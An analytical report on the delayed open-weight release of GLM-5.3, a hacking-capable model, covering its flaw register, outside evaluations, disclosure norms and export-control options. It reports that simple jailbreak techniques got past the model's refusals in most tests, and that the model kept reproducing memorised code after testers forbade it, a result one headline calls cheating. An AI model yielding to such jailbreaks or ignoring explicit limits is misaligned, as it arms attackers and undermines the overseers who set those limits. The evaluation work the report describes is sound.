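Mythos 5 is a version of Anthropic's closed Fable 5 without its hacking safeguards, and only vetted organisations can use it. GLM-5.3's narrow win on CyberGym means less than it seems. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) points out that the test uses known flaws, and that scores depend heavily on how much the testers tell the model about each one. An older model's success rate rose from 3.45% to 17.12% when testers gave it more information. On the two tests of attack-building, GLM-5.3 at least doubled its predecessor's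 scores but stayed well behind Mythos 5.

Gabriel Wagner, who researches AI governance at Concordia AI, told Baptista and Chen of Reuters that, as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had previously cited safety publicly as its reason for delaying open weights. Concordia AI later wrote a risk framework with Z.ai, so Wagner is not a neutral observer. But his view is consistent with a survey by Casper and colleagues, which a year earlier had found no mention of staged release in the documentation of any of ten leading open developers.

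The safeguards Z.ai described were less suited to an open model. The company said it had built systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. It said it would also limit the most sensitive hacking functions to verified users. Only the trained refusals come with the weights. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, Z.ai acknowledged on X that it could not control how people used or modified the model after release.

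While it was still holding back the main model's weights, Z.ai published those of GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller version with 320 billion parameters, under the permissive MIT licence. Anthropic later reported that Flash had built a reliable attack on Chrome for $20.40 at Z.ai's prices, according to the French news site Le Fil IA (2026), in an AI-written summary of an article in The Decoder. If Flash was that capable, delaying the larger model gave less protection than Z.ai's announcement implied.

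The delay probably cost Z.ai little, since customers could pay to use GLM-5.3 through its service in the meantime. The company's shares fell nearly 4% on the day of the announcement, but an analyst quoted in eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) pointed to its losses and running costs, not to the delay. A developer that earned nothing until it published its model might find a two-week delay harder to accept.

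### The flaw ledger

With the announcement, Z.ai opened a public register of 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, including the Linux kernel. Z.ai rated 1,097 of them critical or high severity. When noze checked the register on 18 August, Z.ai had disclosed 53. The other 2,383, or 98%, were under embargo, meaning the finders were keeping the details private to give maintainers time to fix the flaws.

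The register also lists who submitted the flaws. One company, Clouditera Security, submitted 1,364, or 56%. Laboratories at Tsinghua and Nankai universities submitted 325 and 212, and the security company nsfocus 205. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals in Cybersecurity* (2026) also names Qi An Xin, Venustech and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab among Z.ai's partners. noze concludes that the totals reflect a coordinated programme, not what a model can do alone. That seems right, because the register does not show how many flaws these experts would have found with another model, or how many false leads they discarded.

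Checking false leads can take up most of the work. CyberGym describes an earlier search in which models produced 759 crashes in 60 projects. People checked the crashes by hand and found nine previously unknown flaws, about one for every 84 crashes. The ratio for GLM-5.3 may be much better, but someone still has to check the crashes it produces.

The ledger is the largest published record of defensive work with Z.ai's models. Z.ai's chosen partners found these flaws through controlled access before the company published the weights, so the ledger does not show that defenders needed the weights. For defenders outside that group, Z.ai started Open Source Shield, a programme that audits selected projects, and OpenVuln, a service that scans code for flaws, as described in a WIRED story reposted by traeai. Maintainers of open-source software can use such services without downloading anything, since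 their code is already public.

Public weights matter more to a bank or hospital whose rules forbid it to send private code to another company. Such organisations could not use GLM-5.3 until its weights came out, as noze notes. They could have used GLM-5.2 in the meantime, so the release gave them a better tool than the one already available.

### What two weeks can achieve for patching

Software developers already have customs about how long to keep a flaw secret. In an oss-sec mailing list thread about disclosure now that language models are in use, Dahlman (2026) wrote that the open-source security lists accept embargoes of at most 14 days. Jeremy Stanley (2026), who coordinates flaw reports for several large projects, wrote in the same thread that his projects allow up to 90 days, but that their processes were still "bursting at the seams" from the number of reports.

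Two weeks is therefore a recognised waiting period for a single flaw, but it is very short for 2,383 flaws, an average of about nine per project. It is especially short for the many open-source projects that volunteers maintain. Large companies often need more than two weeks too. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) describes flaws in Android that Google's own security researchers reported in November 2025. The Android team patched them 71 days later, within the customary 90 days.

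During the hold, Z.ai could test the model's refusals, and its partners could examine their own products and start the most urgent repairs. The maintainers of 269 projects could not realistically have fixed everything in the ledger. Releasing the weights also made the embargo less useful, because anyone who downloaded the model could search the same code for the same flaws. It is not known how many flaws people rediscovered this way.

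A longer wait would have helped more. A ninety-day delay would have matched the upper limit Stanley described, or Z.ai could have waited until maintainers had fixed most of the critical flaws. But another developer might have published a similar model in the meantime. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview had given defenders about five months before an open model with comparable skills arrived, and OpenAI had spread GPT-2's release over nine months. Z.ai's delay was much shorter than either, though its model was more dangerous than GPT-2.

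### What outside testers found

The US government's testing centre, CAISI, published its assessment on 17 September and called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Anthropic published its own assessment on 29 September. GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) in Anthropic's tests, compared with 56 (14%) for Mythos Preview (Blanco, 2026). The difference is small enough that it could be due to chance.

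Anthropic sells a rival to GLM-5.3 and had justified restricting Mythos Preview by predicting that such skills would spread, so it had an interest in finding the Chinese model both dangerous and poorly protected. But Z.ai's own figures also suggest that the model is dangerous. Z.ai reported a score of 54.4% for GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, close to the 57% that CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview in July on 41 Chrome flaws, although the two set-ups may have differed. The open model arrived about five months after the closed one, within the four-to-seven-month lag that Britain's AISI had estimated.

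This changed quickly. In July the American and British institutes tested Kimi K3, then the strongest open model at hacking. It scored 32% on ExploitBench in CAISI's tests. It could not run code of the attacker's choosing, the most serious outcome, on any of the 41 flaws, while the best closed models did so on about 20 with their safeguards off. DeepLearning.AI cited this as a sign that the alarm about open models might be exaggerated. Anthropic's results for GLM-5.3 two months later suggest that Kimi K3 was a poor guide to what the next open model could do.

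Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic also tested how well GLM-5.3 resisted requests for help with attacks. Simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, depending on the test, but did not work on Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers concluded that Z.ai's lax safeguards significantly increased the hacking ability available to malicious people, though they accepted that defenders could benefit too.

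Stronger refusals in GLM-5.3 might have deterred some casual users, but Le Fil IA reports that unrestricted versions were already circulating by the time of Anthropic's report. Most of the added danger therefore comes from openly releasing a model this capable, and stronger refusals would not have reduced it much.

In late October the security company Irregular reported how GLM-5.3 performed in 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents. The attacks required a model to choose a route into a network, complete steps that depended on one another, and recover when something failed. The publicly released version refused none of the tasks and completed three of the 13 at least once, according to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026). *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that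 this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, though GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models.

Succeeding at least once shows that an attack is possible, but an intruder on a defended network may get only one chance. Irregular used the officially released file, so Z.ai's two weeks of safety work during the delay did not remove the model's ability to carry out long attacks or make it refuse them in this test.

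Irregular also hid flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had relied partly on its memory of the code. A model that remembers the original code can spot what the testers changed, but its memory would not help it find a real undiscovered flaw, because the remembered version would contain the flaw too. Tests of this kind may therefore overstate how well a model finds new flaws. Irregular had seen the same behaviour in closed models.

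GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after Irregular had explicitly told it not to. Defenders who want to give the model access to their own systems need it to stay within the limits they set. Irregular advised them to monitor the model's reasoning and actions as well as its answers.

Japan's AI Safety Institute published another evaluation on 30 October. According to 日本時事新聞 (2026), it found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as the previous model at developing attack code. This result agrees with Z.ai's own ExploitBench scores. By November, testers in two governments and two companies had found that the model showed strong hacking ability in laboratory tests, where nobody was defending the target.

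### A quiet September and "Black October"

On 6 October Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, argued that the warnings had been exaggerated. More than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He also suggested that if someone had accidentally released Mythos in April, the world would have been "more or less fine", with more security incidents but no sudden leap in risk. He thought people who wanted to restrict open models had made a testable prediction that was likely to be wrong.

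Lambert (2026) revisited the argument on 30 October in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, after a run of serious flaw disclosures that people were calling "Black October". The disclosures included PHP2Shell and a flaw in GitLab, a service where companies store and manage code. As he wrote, news arrived of a major security incident at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. He said he largely stood by his earlier article but was "nervous about it". He expected an expensive change in how the whole industry works with software, and now doubted that "fine" was the right word for that. He also gave more credit to AI safety researchers who had predicted instability without predicting catastrophe.

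Lambert concluded too much from one quiet month in his first article. Companies may take months to notice an intrusion, and an exploit does not always show which model helped write it. Some of the warnings he criticised were just as hard to test. In April the podcaster Rob Wiblin had said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of Mythos, but he gave no date or measure of disaster, so one calm month could not refute him.

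October's disclosures are weak evidence in the other direction. A disclosure means that somebody found and reported a flaw, which is what defenders are supposed to do, and a wave of them could come from attackers, defenders or both. The events of 2026 differ a good deal in how clearly anyone has tied them to a type of model:

| Event | Publicly reported link to AI |
| --- | --- |
| More than 10,000 flaws found through Anthropic's restricted programme | Defenders using a closed model, Mythos Preview |
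| 2,436 flaws in Z.ai's ledger | Z.ai and its partners using GLM models |
| Break-in at Hugging Face in July | OpenAI's closed models, during a test |
| Attack on Taiwan's government, reported in August | "Open-source AI agents"; Axios names no model |
| Attack on the Firefox browser | Epoch AI, a research group, testing GLM-5.3 |
| PHP2Shell and GitLab disclosures in October | Lambert names no model |
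| Binance incident in October | Lambert names no model |

The Taiwan attack is the only case in the table in which attackers reportedly used openly available AI against a real target. The security company Dream reported it in the same week that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, before the weights came out, so the attackers cannot have used the published model. The phrase "open-source AI agents" is also ambiguous, because it may refer to the software that directs a model, which can work with closed models too.

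In an experiment, Epoch AI researchers used GLM-5.3 to make a website that could take files from the computer of anyone who opened it in Firefox. This is the clearest link between the model and a new attack on widely used software. Lambert cites the experiment to argue, correctly, that an exploit is only one part of a crime, since a criminal would still have to get people to visit the site. But criminals have long experience luring people to websites, and for most of them finding the exploit was probably harder.

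TechSpot (2026) reports that the number of catalogued flaws fixed in each Linux kernel release had risen to nearly 2,000, after staying at about 500 up to version 6.19. The next version was 7.0, and developers were already working on 7.1 in May, three months before GLM-5.3 was announced, so the increase began without the model. TechSpot credits GLM-5.3 with helping to uncover more than 1,000 critical flaws in open-source projects, but Z.ai's ledger lists that many only if critical and high ratings are counted together, across all the projects and partners.

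Lambert took the strain on security staff, which the *Wall Street Journal* had reported, as a sign of "the system working". It could equally mean that flaws were arriving faster than people could deal with them. To tell which, investigators would need to know how many of October's flaws attackers had exploited before a patch existed, and whether logs from those attacks contained signs of a particular model. The information public by the end of October is not enough to determine whether GLM-5.3 played any part in the vulnerability wave.

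### What controls could still reach

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, warned on 17 August that open models with near-leading hacking skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", and linked to the announcement of GLM-5.3. At that point Z.ai could still have kept the main weights private. Once it published them, efforts to limit misuse could only focus on future models, the places where people get and run GLM-5.3, and the software it might be used to attack.

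Mandatory testing should take place before release. CAISI's assessment appeared at least eleven days after the weights were public, so it could inform defenders but could not affect the decision to publish. If Z.ai had been required to submit the model first, the same findings would have reached someone who could act on them. Z.ai had already set aside two weeks for safety work and given outsiders access, so testing before release looks more practical than it did for earlier Chinese models. However, an American requirement would not legally bind a Chinese company that publishes in China, and the test would also need a threshold above which the developer has to wait.

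Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. He notes that the June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 required a licence only for foreign users, but that Anthropic switched the models off for everyone because it could not check nationalities in real time. Nobody can switch off GLM-5.3 for everyone, and the United States cannot refuse to export a file that a Chinese company has already published.

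It can restrict the chips that Chinese developers use to train later models. This would probably have affected GLM-5.3 less than a model trained from scratch, since Z.ai got all its gains from further training of a base it already had. Restricting the chips people use to run the model would be harder still. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters and normally needs expensive hardware, but noze describes a program that runs GLM-5.2, which is the same size, with about 25 gigabytes of memory by reading parts of the model from disk as needed. The program is slow, which would frustrate someone who needs thousands of attempts, but a patient user could run it at home.

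Model hosts could make GLM-5.3 less convenient to download. By early September, its Hugging Face page showed 410,074 downloads in the previous month and listed 37 compressed copies and three fine-tuned versions. As with Civitai's ban, removing variants that don't refuse requests would mostly affect casual users.

Axios reported in August that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models. A July column in Lawfare had argued that governments should expect everyone to be able to run a model as strong as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. It called keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and recommended that governments concentrate on improving the security of their own systems and those of companies. This argument goes too far for unreleased models, because a few developers still decide whether to release them, but it is probably right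 for GLM-5.3, because fixing a flaw closes it to every attacker, whichever model they use.

Repairs depend on maintainers, who were already short of time before GLM-5.3 came out. In the oss-sec thread, another participant proposed that anyone who publicly discloses a flaw found by AI should at least use the AI to write a possible patch too, and Stanley agreed. Unlike most norms open developers have tried, this one is aimed at people who want to help, who send many of the reports that maintainers are struggling to handle.
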